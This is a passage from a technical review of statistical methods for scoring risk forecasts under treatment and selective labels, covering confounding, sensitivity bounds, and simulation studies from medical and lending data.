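Suppose the 400 high-risk patients in the running example differ in frailty, which doctors notice but do not record. Half are frail and have an untreated risk of 0.6, and the other half have an untreated risk of 0.2. The average untreated risk is still 0.40, so the forecast of 0.40 is right for the group. Doctors treat 180 of the frail patients and 120 of the others, and treatment still halves everyone's risk.

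The 100 untreated high-risk patients now include only 20 frail ones. The frail patients have 12 events and the other 80 have 16, for a frequency of 0.28. The 300 treated patients would have had 108 + 24 = 132 events without treatment, a frequency of 0.44. The hidden gap is 0.16 and the treated share is 0.75, so the weighted event rate in this group is too low by 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12.

The table shows the effect on the scores. The rival forecast again predicts risk under existing care, which is now 0.092 for low-risk patients and 0.235 for high-risk ones.

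| Scoring | O:E ratio, correct forecast | AUC, both forecasts | Brier score, correct forecast | Brier score, existing-care forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.68 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Weighted | 0.78 | 0.652 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Target (nobody treated) | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.150 | 0.161 |

Weighting moves every score towards its target, but not far enough to identify the right forecast. Within a group, the forecast closer to the event rate gets the better Brier score. For high-risk patients, the midpoint between the two forecasts is about 0.32. The true rate of 0.40 is above it and the weighted rate of 0.28 is below it, so the wrong forecast gets the better weighted score.

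Confounding also distorts the AUC. Boyer and colleagues' AUC formula requires exchangeability, which fails here, and the untreated patients make the high-risk group look more like the low-risk group than it is.

None of the earlier diagnostics would reveal the problem. The weights still average exactly 1, the largest is 4, and the weighted average forecast among the untreated equals the average over all 1,000 patients. A doubly robust score would match the weighted one, because both use the same risk groups.

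### When correcting makes matters worse

In this example the treatment effect on the treated high-risk patients is 0.44 − 0.22 = 0.22, which is larger than the hidden gap of 0.16, so correction helps. If the treatment instead cut risk by only a tenth, the effect would be 0.044. The uncorrected O:E ratio would then be 0.94, close to the correct value of 1, while the weighted ratio would stay at 0.78. An evaluator who corrected for treatment would wrongly conclude that a perfect forecast overestimates risk by a wide margin.

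If the treatment helps and doctors tend to treat sicker patients, the hidden gap exceeds the treatment effect exactly when t is greater than r₀. Treated patients then have more events than untreated patients with the same recorded facts, so the treatment appears to do harm. With the weak treatment, the high-risk frequencies would be 0.396 with treatment and 0.28 without. An evaluator who knows from trials that the treatment works should therefore use the same weights to estimate its effect. An estimate that shows harm is a partial warning sign that the uncorrected score may well be closer to the truth than the corrected one.

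*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* reports a result of this kind. Under Keogh and van Geloven's weighted method, its model looked miscalibrated in the same direction with every estimator and in both cohorts. An attempt to recover the treatment effects under the same assumptions gave qualitatively reversed effects. The researchers suspect residual confounding, which would also affect the outcomes they constructed for their main evaluation. The rule above is for a single treatment decision and does not carry over exactly to repeated ones, but it suggests giving little credence to the weighted method's finding of miscalibration.

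An apparent treatment effect in the right direction is only weak evidence that the corrected scores are accurate. With the original treatment, high-risk patients have event frequencies of 0.22 if treated and 0.28 if untreated. The drug appears to cut risk by a fifth when it actually halves it, and the O:E ratio is still wrong by 0.22.

### Bounds instead of a single score

If the evaluator cannot rule out a hidden confounder, they can honestly report only a range for a score. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, derives such ranges for most of the usual scores. It deals with *selective labels*, where outcomes are observed only for cases that past decision-makers selected. A bank, for instance, sees defaults only on the loans it made. Scoring untreated risk has the same structure, with the untreated patients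 as the selected cases.

Their starting point is the *confounding function*,

δ(x) = event rate among unselected cases − event rate among selected cases,

where both rates are for the outcome under selection and for cases with recorded facts x. In the example it is the hidden gap, r₁ − r₀. The true event rate among cases with facts x is the rate among selected cases plus the unselected share times δ(x). Exchangeability says that δ(x) is zero everywhere. Rambachan and colleagues let the evaluator choose a lower and an upper limit for it, and then find the lowest and highest scores that those limits allow.

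*Worst-case bounds* assume nothing about the missing outcomes. In the example, the untreated patients had 50 + 28 = 78 events. Without treatment, the 400 treated patients could have had from 0 to 400 events. The forecasts add up to 220 events, so the O:E ratio is between 78/220 = 0.35 and 478/220 = 2.17. The range for the event rate is as wide as the treated share, here 0.40, however many patients the evaluator has.

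*Outcome-ratio bounds* limit the ratio of the missing risk to the observed risk. Suppose the treated patients' risk without treatment was between half and double that of similar untreated patients. The 100 treated low-risk patients would then have had 5 to 20 events, and the 300 treated high-risk patients 42 to 168. The O:E ratio is between 125/220 = 0.57 and 266/220 = 1.21.

| Measure, correct forecast | Weighted | Ratio between ½ and 2 | No assumption | Truth |
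|---|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.78 | 0.57 to 1.21 | 0.35 to 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.140 | 0.128 to 0.165 | 0.116 to 0.256 | 0.150 |
| Event frequency where the forecast is 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.49 | 0.07 to 0.82 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate, threshold 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.78 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.73 |

Knowing how doctors choose can narrow the range from one side. If the evaluator is sure that doctors favour the sicker of two similar patients, the ratio is at least 1 and the O:E ratio is between 0.78, which is the weighted score, and 1.21.

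For the Brier score, the sign of (1 − 2p), where p is the forecast, determines whether the highest or lowest plausible risk is the worst case. The upper bound therefore uses the highest plausible risk for cases with forecasts below 0.5 and the lowest for the rest.

*Proxy outcomes* can replace a guess about the ratio with data. A bank may know whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card, and a hospital may know the later health of patients whom nobody tested for a heart attack. This method assumes that the proxy agrees with the true outcome as often among unselected cases as among selected ones. Suppose 8 per cent of rejected applicants defaulted on a card, and card and loan outcomes disagree for 3 per cent of accepted applicants. Under the assumption, the outcomes would also disagree for 3 per cent of rejected applicants. Their default rate on the loan would then be between 5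 per cent, if all of that 3 per cent defaulted on the card but would have repaid the loan, and 11 per cent, if all of them repaid the card but would have defaulted on the loan. The method is harder to use for treatments, because the proxy has to reflect what would have happened without the drug, and the drug may have changed the proxy too.

An instrumental variable, such as the chance assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges, can also supply limits on the confounding function.

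All these ranges treat the observed frequencies as exact, but the frequencies are estimates (28 events among 100 patients could easily have been 20 or 36), so a confidence interval has to extend beyond both ends of the range. Rambachan and colleagues give a doubly robust estimator for each end of the Brier range, with standard errors.

### Why error rates need a different calculation

The O:E ratio and the Brier score are easy to bound because the unknown event rates enter them linearly and their denominators are known. The true positive rate is harder to bound because the unknown event rates appear in both its numerator (events among flagged patients) and its denominator (events among all patients).

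Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives an impossible upper bound on the rate. With a ratio between ½ and 2, the numerator is between 70 and 196 and the denominator is between 125 and 266. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives 157 per cent, because this assumes many events among the flagged patients in the numerator but few among the same patients in the denominator.

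The evaluator has to use the same set of risks in the numerator and the denominator. The rate is highest, at 196/251 = 0.78, when the treated high-risk patients, whom the forecast flags, have their maximum of 168 events and the treated low-risk patients have their minimum of 5. It is lowest, at 70/140 = 0.50, when the treated high-risk patients have their minimum and the treated low-risk patients have their maximum.

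With thousands of kinds of patient, this becomes a *linear-fractional program*, which maximises or minimises the ratio of two linear functions, subject to limits on each unknown. The Charnes–Cooper transformation turns it into an ordinary linear program, which standard software can solve. The transformation treats one over the denominator as an extra unknown and multiplies all the other unknowns by it, which fixes the new denominator at 1. In simulations with as few as 500 cases, Rambachan and colleagues' estimates of the bounds on a true positive rate were within 0.004 of the correct bounds on average.

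### Loan applications in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third were funded, meaning the bank approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms. Of the funded loans, 2.0 per cent defaulted within five months. The researchers trained a credit score on some of the funded loans and evaluated it on separate data.

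They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded facts, and varied the upper limit on the ratio.

| Score | No hidden confounding | Upper limit on the ratio | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.143 | 2 | 0.138 to 0.182 |
| AUC | 0.637 | 1.5 | 0.575 to 0.705 |

The AUC range runs from a score that barely ranks applicants to one that is moderately useful. The range may be wider than necessary, because the researchers bounded the ROC curve point by point and then measured the areas under the resulting curves. There may be no single set of hidden default rates that produces all the worst points at once.

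The Brier score of 0.143 is oddly high. When 2 per cent of loans default, giving every applicant a risk of 0.02 would score about 0.02, which is far better. Either the credit score's predicted risks were far above real default rates, or the evaluation data contained a much higher share of defaults than the funded loans as a whole. These figures are therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of how well a bank can forecast default.

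The study's most useful idea is the *breakdown level*, the strength of confounding at which a conclusion no longer follows from the data. With no hidden confounding, the Brier score was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those above, so the credit score seemed to work less well for poorer applicants. The bounds for the two groups begin to overlap at a ratio of 1.69. Anyone who attributes the difference to hidden confounding would have to argue that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. They would also have to argue that the confounding differed between the groups, since the overlap comes from comparing the worst case for richer applicants with the best case for poorer ones.

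The AUC differed little between poorer applicants (0.616) and richer ones (0.603) to begin with, and at a ratio of 1.25 the two ranges overlapped almost completely.

The assumption that unfunded applicants were no safer is debatable. The paper itself suggests that some people turned down the bank's terms because they had an offer from a competitor. Those people were presumably safer than their records showed, which would put the ratio below 1 for them.

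Hidden confounding can also affect who gets a loan. The researchers built a cautious credit score from the upper bound on each applicant's risk, with a ratio of up to 2. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the cautious one would change 10.1 per cent of decisions.

### Comparing two forecasts

A comparison can be clearer than either score alone, because the same missing outcomes affect both forecasts. With a ratio between ½ and 2, the Brier score in the running example is between 0.128 and 0.165 for the correct forecast and between 0.109 and 0.188 for the existing-care forecast. Bounding the difference directly shows that the correct forecast is between 0.019 worse and 0.023 better. Subtracting one score's range from the other gives a range nearly three times as wide, from 0.056 worse to 0.060 better, because its extremes again assume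 different risks for the same patients.

It still includes zero, so the data cannot show which forecast is better. The breakdown level is more informative. Weighting favours the existing-care forecast, but the ranking reverses once the treated patients' untreated risk is 1.18 times that of similar untreated patients. A doctor who knows the ward would probably find a ratio that large plausible. The weighted finding that the correct forecast overestimates risk is slightly more robust, since this risk ratio must reach 1.51 to bring the O:E ratio up to 1.

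Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, develop this idea for comparing an algorithm's decisions with people's existing decisions. If neither would select a patient, that patient's unknown outcome affects the accuracy of both equally and drops out of the difference. This narrows the range of possible differences in accuracy. The range for precision is no narrower, because precision concerns only the selected patients and so nothing drops out.

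They applied this to about 48,000 synthetic records, which preserve the means and covariances of real data on patients considered for a care programme. They asked whether an algorithm alone would do as well as doctors who could see its score, measured by negative predictive value, the share of unselected patients who did not need the programme. Bounding the difference directly showed that the algorithm alone did worse in every subgroup except White patients under 65. With separate ranges, the result was clear only for patients aged 65 and over. Guerdan and colleagues caution that this is not a conclusive assessment of the programme. They also found that in small samples the separate ranges contained the true difference more often, because they are wider and leave more room for estimation error.

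Some comparisons need no limit on confounding. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a better algorithm could replace one already in use. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by how similar the groups' rates of positive decisions are. If the data show that the current algorithm is not on the frontier of the best possible trade-offs, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. The result covers decisions rather than probabilities, so it does not directly apply to Brier scores.

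### Tilting the missing outcomes

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, calculate one score for each assumed strength of confounding. This shows how the score changes between the extremes, which a range alone does not. They study forecasts tested in one population and intended for another whose outcomes are missing. The same mathematics applies when the missing outcomes are those of treated patients.

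Their *exponential tilt* multiplies the odds of the event by the same factor, e^η, for every case with a missing outcome. In the notation used above,

r₁ = e^η r₀ / (1 − r₀ + e^η r₀).

When η is zero, the missing cases have the same risk as similar observed ones, and when η is positive, they have higher risk. The evaluator keeps the observed losses unchanged, uses r₁ to fill in the expected losses for the missing cases, and plots the average loss against η.

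An event rate from another source can help to choose η. Suppose a registry from before the drug existed shows that 22 per cent of such patients had the event. In the running example, an η of about 0.61 matches that rate and gives a Brier score of 0.154. This is closer to the true 0.150 than the weighted score of 0.140, but not exact, because the tilt raises risk in both groups while the hidden confounder affected only one. The O:E ratio becomes exactly 1, but only because the evaluator fitted η to the registry's rate. Dividing that rate by the mean forecast gives the same ratio without any tilt.

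Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate the method with the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, in which some patients agreed to randomisation and others declined. They fitted a model of ten-year mortality to surgery patients who had declined, then estimated its Brier score for those who had agreed, without using outcomes from that group. Ten-year mortality among those who declined was 18.6 per cent. They varied the assumed rate among those who agreed from half to double that, which corresponds to η between −0.95 and 1.25. The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

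Most of this movement has little to do with the model. The Brier score of a forecast of 0.186 for everyone would go from 0.09 to 0.27 over the same range of mortality, because the death rate changes. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is useful should therefore run the same analysis on the scaled Brier score too.

The tilt also offers less protection than the doubly robust methods described earlier. The version the researchers used for yes-or-no outcomes gives the right score only if the outcome model is right, even if the model of who has missing outcomes is perfect. They also give a version that needs only one of the two models to be right, but it rules out the more flexible fitting methods.

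### How much confounding is plausible?

All these methods need a number that the data do not contain. Ranges of ½ to 2 and 0.8 to 1.25 for the ratio can both seem reasonable, and the conclusion often depends on which one is used.

The number also depends on the scale. Without treatment, the treated high-risk patients in the running example would have had 1.57 times the risk of the untreated ones. A popular alternative, the *marginal sensitivity model*, limits how far the hidden factor changes the odds of treatment. Those odds were 3 to 1 in the high-risk group as a whole and 9 to 1 for frail patients, so the strength of confounding on this scale is 3. A limit of 3 on this scale allows the risk ratio to be anywhere from a third to 3, as long as risks stay between 0 and 1, which is a much wider range than the actual ratio of 1.57 requires. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to set limits on outcomes,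 because it is hard to reason about how a hidden factor influenced the past choices of judges, doctors or managers.

As a benchmark, many researchers leave out a recorded variable, measure the confounding this creates, and ask whether a hidden factor could plausibly matter more. If the evaluator in the running example left out the risk group, the treated patients' estimated untreated risk would be 0.235, against 0.13 for the untreated, a gap of 0.105 and a ratio of 1.81. The weighted scores favor the existing-care forecast, but that result is no longer guaranteed once the ratio reaches 1.18, so a hidden factor much weaker than the risk group could overturn it.

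In *Calibrated sensitivity models*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) build the benchmark into the analysis by assuming that hidden confounding is at most a chosen multiple of measured confounding. ("Calibrated" here does not refer to the calibration of forecasts.) The confidence interval can then include the uncertainty in the benchmark, which can make a conclusion look more or less robust than the usual informal comparison does. The paper studies treatment effects, but the approach could also be used for scores.

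They acknowledge that an analyst can abuse the benchmark by leaving out only a weak variable. The benchmark is then small, and the analyst can say that a hidden factor would have to be many times stronger than the measured one to change the result. Leaving out one variable at a time also understates measured confounding when several variables carry similar information, because the others make up for the missing one. The comparison depends on whether it uses gaps or ratios, too. In the running example, frailty creates a larger gap than leaving out the risk group does (0.16 against 0.105) but a smaller ratio (1.57 against 1.81), so an analyst could truthfully call it stronger or weaker than the benchmark.

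*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) uses each recorded variable as a benchmark, measuring how much it improves prediction of the outcome, how much it changes the adjustment for selection, and how closely those two influences align. An expert can then consider a more concrete question, such as whether a hidden factor could explain more than 5 per cent of the remaining variation in outcomes.

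Partial records of the selection process may also help. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates a bound on a model's error when only some of the factors behind selection are available. In its experiments, the estimates improved as more factors became available, but the method performed well even with one.

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, point out that the true strength of confounding can differ arbitrarily from any benchmark or breakdown level calculated from observational data alone. They therefore also use a randomised trial of the same treatment. For each assumed strength, they calculate the range of treatment effects compatible with the records and test whether the trial's estimate falls inside it. The smallest strength that passes is a lower bound on the true one. In the running example,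 the records suggest that treatment lowers the high-risk patients' event rate by 6 percentage points, while a trial in the same group would show a reduction of about 20. A large enough trial would therefore rule out a strength of zero.

The method requires that patients with the same recorded facts benefit equally on average in the trial and in the records, and that the records include every kind of patient in the trial. It can prove that an assumed strength of confounding is too small, but it cannot prove that it is large enough, because two strong hidden factors could push the estimated effect in opposite directions and leave it close to the trial's.

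## Simulations in which the right score is known

The target score is unknown in real records, so nobody can check how close a correction came to it. In a simulation, researchers invent the patients and generate each one's outcome with and without treatment, so they can calculate the target score directly. They can then repeat the simulation thousands of times to measure a method's *bias* (its average error) and its *spread* (the standard deviation of its results across data sets). A real evaluator has only one data set, so the spread can matter as much as the bias.

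### Treatment decided once

Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated 15 scenarios, 10,000 times each. In every run they fitted a forecast to 1,000 untreated people and tested it on another 1,000, some of whom got a treatment that lowered their risk. In twelve scenarios, risk depended on two recorded predictors, and both the forecast and the model for the weights had the right form. The table shows three of these twelve, in which about half of the test group was treated. Standard deviations are in brackets.

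| Who got treatment | Measure | Target | Uncorrected | Subset | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly higher-risk people | O:E ratio | 1.00 (0.09) | 0.76 (0.07) | 1.01 (0.13) | 1.00 (0.13) |
| | c-index | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.63 (0.02) | 0.65 (0.03) | 0.66 (0.05) |
| A random half | O:E ratio | 1.00 (0.09) | 0.79 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.11) |
| | c-index | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.66 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.03) | 0.67 (0.03) |
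| Nearly everyone above 18% risk | O:E ratio | 1.00 (0.09) | 0.72 (0.07) | 1.01 (0.16) | 0.98 (0.44) |
| | c-index | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.59 (0.03) | 0.60 (0.04) | 0.57 (0.15) |

When doctors were more likely to treat higher-risk people, weighting brought the O:E ratio from 0.76 back to 1.00. This is weak evidence for weighting, because the forecast was right for everyone and dropping the treated people gave 1.01. The c-index is a better test. Weighting came slightly closer to the target c-index on average (0.66, against 0.65 from dropping the treated people), but its estimates varied more. In a single data set of this size, its typical error would be about 0.05, compared with a little under 0.04 from dropping the treated people.

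Under the strict threshold, positivity held in theory but failed in practice. By the simulation's formula, about a quarter of people had a risk above 0.25, and fewer than one in a thousand of them went untreated. Only about one data set in 40 would include any of these untreated people, each with a weight over 1,000. The weighted O:E ratio averaged 0.98, still close to the right value, but its standard deviation was 0.44, so any single result would be nearly useless. The weighted c-index was worse on average than the uncorrected one.

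Capping the weights at their 98th percentile cut the standard deviation of the O:E ratio to 0.17, with a mean of 1.00. But it also gave a c-index of 0.60, the same as the subset score, so the cap reduced the noise largely by removing the correction.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues also tried an incomplete version of weighting, which keeps the treated people and weights everyone by one over the probability of the treatment they got. This imitates a trial in which half the people get treatment, so it is the wrong comparison for a forecast of untreated risk. With a treatment that cut the odds of the event by 70 per cent, it gave an O:E ratio of 0.68 whether a quarter, a half or three quarters of people had been on treatment. When a quarter had, the uncorrected ratio was 0.80, so this version made the error worse.

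### Adding a hidden confounder

In the remaining three scenarios, an unrecorded factor raised people's risk and also made treatment more likely. The scenarios differ in how strongly the factor affected the event. (The paper's prose calls the weakest association negative, but its table of scenarios gives a positive coefficient.)

| Odds of the event per standard deviation of the hidden factor | Target O:E | Uncorrected | Subset | Weighted |
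|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| × 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| × 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Weighting improved the estimates in the mildest scenario and made them worse in the other two. In the strongest scenario, an evaluator who corrected for treatment would conclude that a well-calibrated forecast overstated risk by a factor of more than 2.5. The uncorrected c-index in that scenario (0.61) was also closer to the target of 0.62 than the corrected one (0.57).

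These results fit the rule that correction backfires once the hidden gap in untreated risk exceeds the treatment's effect. The O:E ratios imply that treatment lowered the treated people's risk by about 0.10 in all three scenarios, and that the hidden gap was about 0.05, 0.13 and 0.25.

This is more worrying if real hidden factors are strong. The hidden factor explains twice as much of the variation in log-odds as the two recorded predictors together in the scenario where harm first appears, and eight times as much in the strongest scenario. A hidden factor that explains more than all the recorded predictors seems unlikely when the records are detailed, but quite possible when they contain only age and sex.

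Weighting gave a slightly worse O:E ratio than the plain subset in all three scenarios. This is probably because people who went untreated despite a high recorded risk tended to have a favourable hidden factor, and weighting counts those people several times.

### Choosing between two forecasts

Boyer and colleagues designed their first experiment to see which forecast would do best on each score. The outcome was continuous, so they used the mean squared error; the Brier score is the same measure for yes-or-no outcomes. Treatment lowered the outcome by 3 units, and about half of the people received it. In each of 10,000 runs, they split 1,000 people into a training half and a test half. They fitted one forecast to all the training records without weights, and used weights to fit another to the outcome without treatment. They fitted both forecasts twice, once with a formula of the right form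 and once with a straight line, which was wrong because the true relationship was curved.

| Form of the forecast | Fitted to | Uncorrected error | Weighted error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Records as they stood | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Right | Outcome without treatment | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Records as they stood | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Wrong | Outcome without treatment | 19.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

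The uncorrected error chose the wrong forecast in both pairs, and the weighted error matched the truth in every row. The figure of 5.5 is easy to reproduce. The best forecast has an error of 1.0 from unavoidable noise, and it is also 3 units too high for the treated half, which adds 9 × ½ = 4.5. (The printed design has noise that grows with the predictor, but the reported errors fit noise with a constant variance of 1.)

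The straight-line results are arguably more useful to practitioners, whose forecasts never have exactly the right form. Weighting ranked the two correctly even without a good forecast.

In 100,000 synthetic cases with yes-or-no outcomes, Coston and colleagues found the same reversal between a forecast trained on all the records and a forecast of untreated risk. The event would have occurred in 40 per cent of cases if none had been treated and in 4 per cent if all had been. The observed rate was 17 per cent. The cases came from two equally large groups with the same risks, but 71 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other were treated. Scoring only the untreated cases also gave inaccurate curves, and the doubly robust curves came closest to the true ones.

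When Coston and colleagues weakened the treatment so that it halved risk instead of cutting it by 90%, the two forecasts ranked cases almost equally well, but the forecast of untreated risk was still better calibrated. They also added treatment as a predictor to the forecast trained on all the records, but its calibration curve showed that it still badly underestimated untreated risk among the treated cases.

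Their experiment also shows that a fairness correction can create a disparity in the quantity that matters, here a generalised false negative rate for untreated outcomes. Before any adjustment, this rate was 0.50 in both groups, while the version based on observed outcomes was 0.58 in one and 0.56 in the other. A standard adjustment brought the observed rates to 0.63 in both groups, but the rates for untreated outcomes became 0.58 and 0.64.

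This simulation demonstrates the doubly robust method more than it tests it. Coston and colleagues present the main comparison as curves and report no repeated runs. Both of their auxiliary models had the right form, so weighting alone or outcome modelling alone would also have worked. Their outcome model was also the forecast of untreated risk that they were judging, so the simulation cannot show how much a wrong outcome model would favour that forecast.

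### When an auxiliary model is wrong

The second experiment by Boyer and colleagues does test double robustness. They simulated three predictors, gave treatment to 55 per cent of people, and scored a deliberately imperfect forecast of the untreated outcome. To make an auxiliary model wrong, they left out its squared terms. The table shows means over 10,000 runs, with standard deviations in brackets. (The paper multiplies its standard deviations by √n. Its bias figures imply that n is 1,000, so the ones below are divided by √1,000.)

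| Method | Model that was wrong | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 0.211 | 0.784 |
| Uncorrected | – | 0.207 (0.006) | 0.742 (0.016) |
| Conditional loss | None | 0.212 (0.011) | 0.783 (0.024) |
| Weighting | None | 0.212 (0.016) | 0.782 (0.040) |
| Doubly robust | None | 0.211 (0.014) | 0.783 (0.038) |
| Weighting | Propensity | 0.221 (0.011) | 0.762 (0.028) |
| Doubly robust | Propensity | 0.212 (0.011) | 0.782 (0.027) |
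| Conditional loss | Outcome | 0.217 (0.011) | 0.777 (0.025) |
| Doubly robust | Outcome | 0.211 (0.020) | 0.783 (0.042) |

On average, the doubly robust score matched the right score when only one of the two models was wrong, as theory predicts. When both were wrong, every method was biased according to the text, but the table has no figures for that case. With flexible models that fit smooth curves, the table shows that the Brier score was off by 0.8 per cent for conditional loss, 1.1 per cent for weighting and 0.1 per cent for the doubly robust score.

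The methods differed more in spread than in bias. When both models were right, weighting would need about 2.4 times as many patients as conditional loss to give an equally precise Brier score, and the doubly robust score was in between. But when the outcome model was wrong, the doubly robust score varied more than any other method, because it stayed right on average only by making large corrections to that model's bad predictions.

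Weighted estimates became noticeably less variable when the propensity model was wrong, because the wrong model produced less extreme weights. An evaluator choosing between the models by standard error would therefore have preferred the wrong one.

In this table, the uncorrected Brier score had a typical error of about 0.007, smaller than that of any corrected version (0.011 for conditional loss and 0.016 for weighting). It was slightly biased, but it varied much less because it used everybody's outcomes. The test set would have to be about four times as large before conditional loss did better, and about twelve times as large before weighting did. For the AUC, all the corrected scores were already better than the uncorrected one at the size simulated.

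This seems to be partly luck. The event rate was 66 per cent among untreated people and 32 per cent among treated ones, and outcomes at those two rates are about equally uncertain, so treatment changed the Brier score very little. Such luck is not reliable, since choosing by the uncorrected error in the first experiment led to the wrong forecast. Still, with a few hundred patients, a corrected Brier score may be no closer to the truth than an uncorrected one, even if the correction method is unbiased.

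### Policies that last for several visits

Keogh and van Geloven simulated treatment decisions at five visits. A health marker predicted the event, prompted doctors to start treatment and improved once treatment began. Nobody stopped treatment after starting it. Each of the 1,000 runs had 3,000 patients in the validation data. To get the target scores, they simulated those patients twice more, once with nobody ever treated and once with everybody treated from the start.

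The three main scenarios all satisfied the causal assumptions. In one, the forecast was right. In another, it came from a population with a higher underlying risk and so was too high. In the third, it used a noisy measurement of the marker. The table gives the results for the "never treated" policy.

| Forecast | Measure | Target | Subset | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | O:E ratio | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
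| | AUC | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.572 |
| | Scaled Brier score | 1.2% | −3.0% | 1.2% |
| Too high | O:E ratio | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |
| | Scaled Brier score | −5.4% | 1.9% | −5.4% |
| Noisy marker | O:E ratio | 1.008 | 1.152 | 1.008 |
| | AUC | 0.554 | 0.596 | 0.554 |

The subset score made the right forecast look miscalibrated and the one that was too high look almost well calibrated. People with early events had less time to start treatment, so too many of them were left in the "never treated" subset. This inflated the subset's event rate, which offset much of the overestimate in the forecast that was too high. The problem hardly arises for the "always treated" policy, because the decision at the first visit determines who is in that subset. There, the subset O:E ratio for the right forecast was as accurate as the corrected one.

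Artificial censoring with weights was almost exactly right on average in all three scenarios. But the reported standard errors imply that, in a single run, the corrected scaled Brier score for the right forecast was typically off by about 1 percentage point, when its target was only 1.2%. So even with 3,000 patients and every assumption satisfied, one evaluation could easily fail to distinguish this weak forecast from a useless one.

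Keogh and van Geloven then violated the assumptions in three further scenarios, with eight variants in total. They ran all the scenarios in two kinds of simulated population. In one, treatment had a weak effect, cutting the risk by the end of follow-up from 70 to 62 per cent. In the other, it had a strong effect, cutting the risk from 59 to 24 per cent, and the marker also mattered more. The next table shows the bias of the corrected scores for "never treated" in four of the variants.

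| What went wrong | O:E ratio, weak treatment | O:E ratio, strong treatment | Scaled Brier score, weak treatment | Scaled Brier score, strong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only about 30 people still untreated after the last visit | −0.007 | −0.026 | +3.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Weights ignored the marker | −0.032 | −0.149 | +1.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Weights used only the marker's first value | −0.013 | −0.108 | −1.2 points | −5.0 points |
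| Weights used the marker's square | −0.012 | −0.152 | +4.2 points | +1.2 points |

No single measure gives a reliable warning. When almost nobody remained untreated, the O:E ratio, which also uses data from people who later leave the policy, stayed close to its correct value. With the weak treatment, the scaled Brier score made the right forecast look almost four times as good as it was. The standard deviation of that score was about 12 percentage points.

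In the weak-treatment population, the corrected score had a smaller bias than the subset score in 58 of 64 comparisons (eight variants, four measures and two policies). With the strong treatment, it did in 52 of 64. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit of the correction. Twelve of the 64 comparisons involve no real violation, because making treatment more common, or using only the marker's first value, causes no problem for a policy that depends only on the first visit. At least three of the 58 wins also look like ties, because the corrected c-index, AUC and scaled Brier score for "always treated" had the same printed bias as the subset scores when the weights ignored the marker.

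### Why two of the studies seem to disagree

In simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, a hidden confounder could make correction worse than doing nothing, but in those by Keogh and van Geloven, correction nearly always gave the better result, even when its assumptions failed. A likely explanation is that the two studies compared correction with different things. Keogh and van Geloven counted only how often it did better than the subset score, which had a large fault for "never treated" and so was easy to improve on. The subset score did better where treatment was decided once and the forecast was right, and weighting was then slightly worse than it on the O:E ratio in all three hidden-confounder scenarios.

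But the choice of comparison is only part of the explanation. The event rates that Keogh and van Geloven report imply an uncorrected O:E ratio for "never treated" of roughly 0.94 with the weak treatment and 0.67 with the strong one. When the weights ignored the marker, the corrected ratios were off by 0.03 and 0.15, so correction would also have been better than no correction.

The larger difference is in the strength of the confounding. In the weak-treatment population, an increase of one standard deviation in the marker raised the rate of events by roughly 15 per cent. The strongest hidden factor that Pajouheshnia and colleagues tried multiplied the odds of the event by six. Their mildest hidden factor produced an error of −0.13, about the same as the largest error from an omitted marker (−0.149). Their correction helped at that strength too, so the two studies agree when the confounding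 is about this weak.

### Simulations from 2026

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* includes a simulation check that uses a perfect forecast. The average forecast was 0.413, and the weighted event frequency was 0.418, or 0.417 when self-normalised. The true mean distance of the calibration curve from the diagonal was zero, and two weighted methods estimated it as 0.006 and 0.003.

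Small positive values like these are expected, because a distance can't be negative and any noise in the curve pushes it up. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) tests ways of reducing this bias in ordinary validation, with 1,000 runs per scenario, including scenarios in which the forecast is exactly right. It doesn't cover a change of policy, where the bias is probably worse because weighting usually makes the curve noisier.

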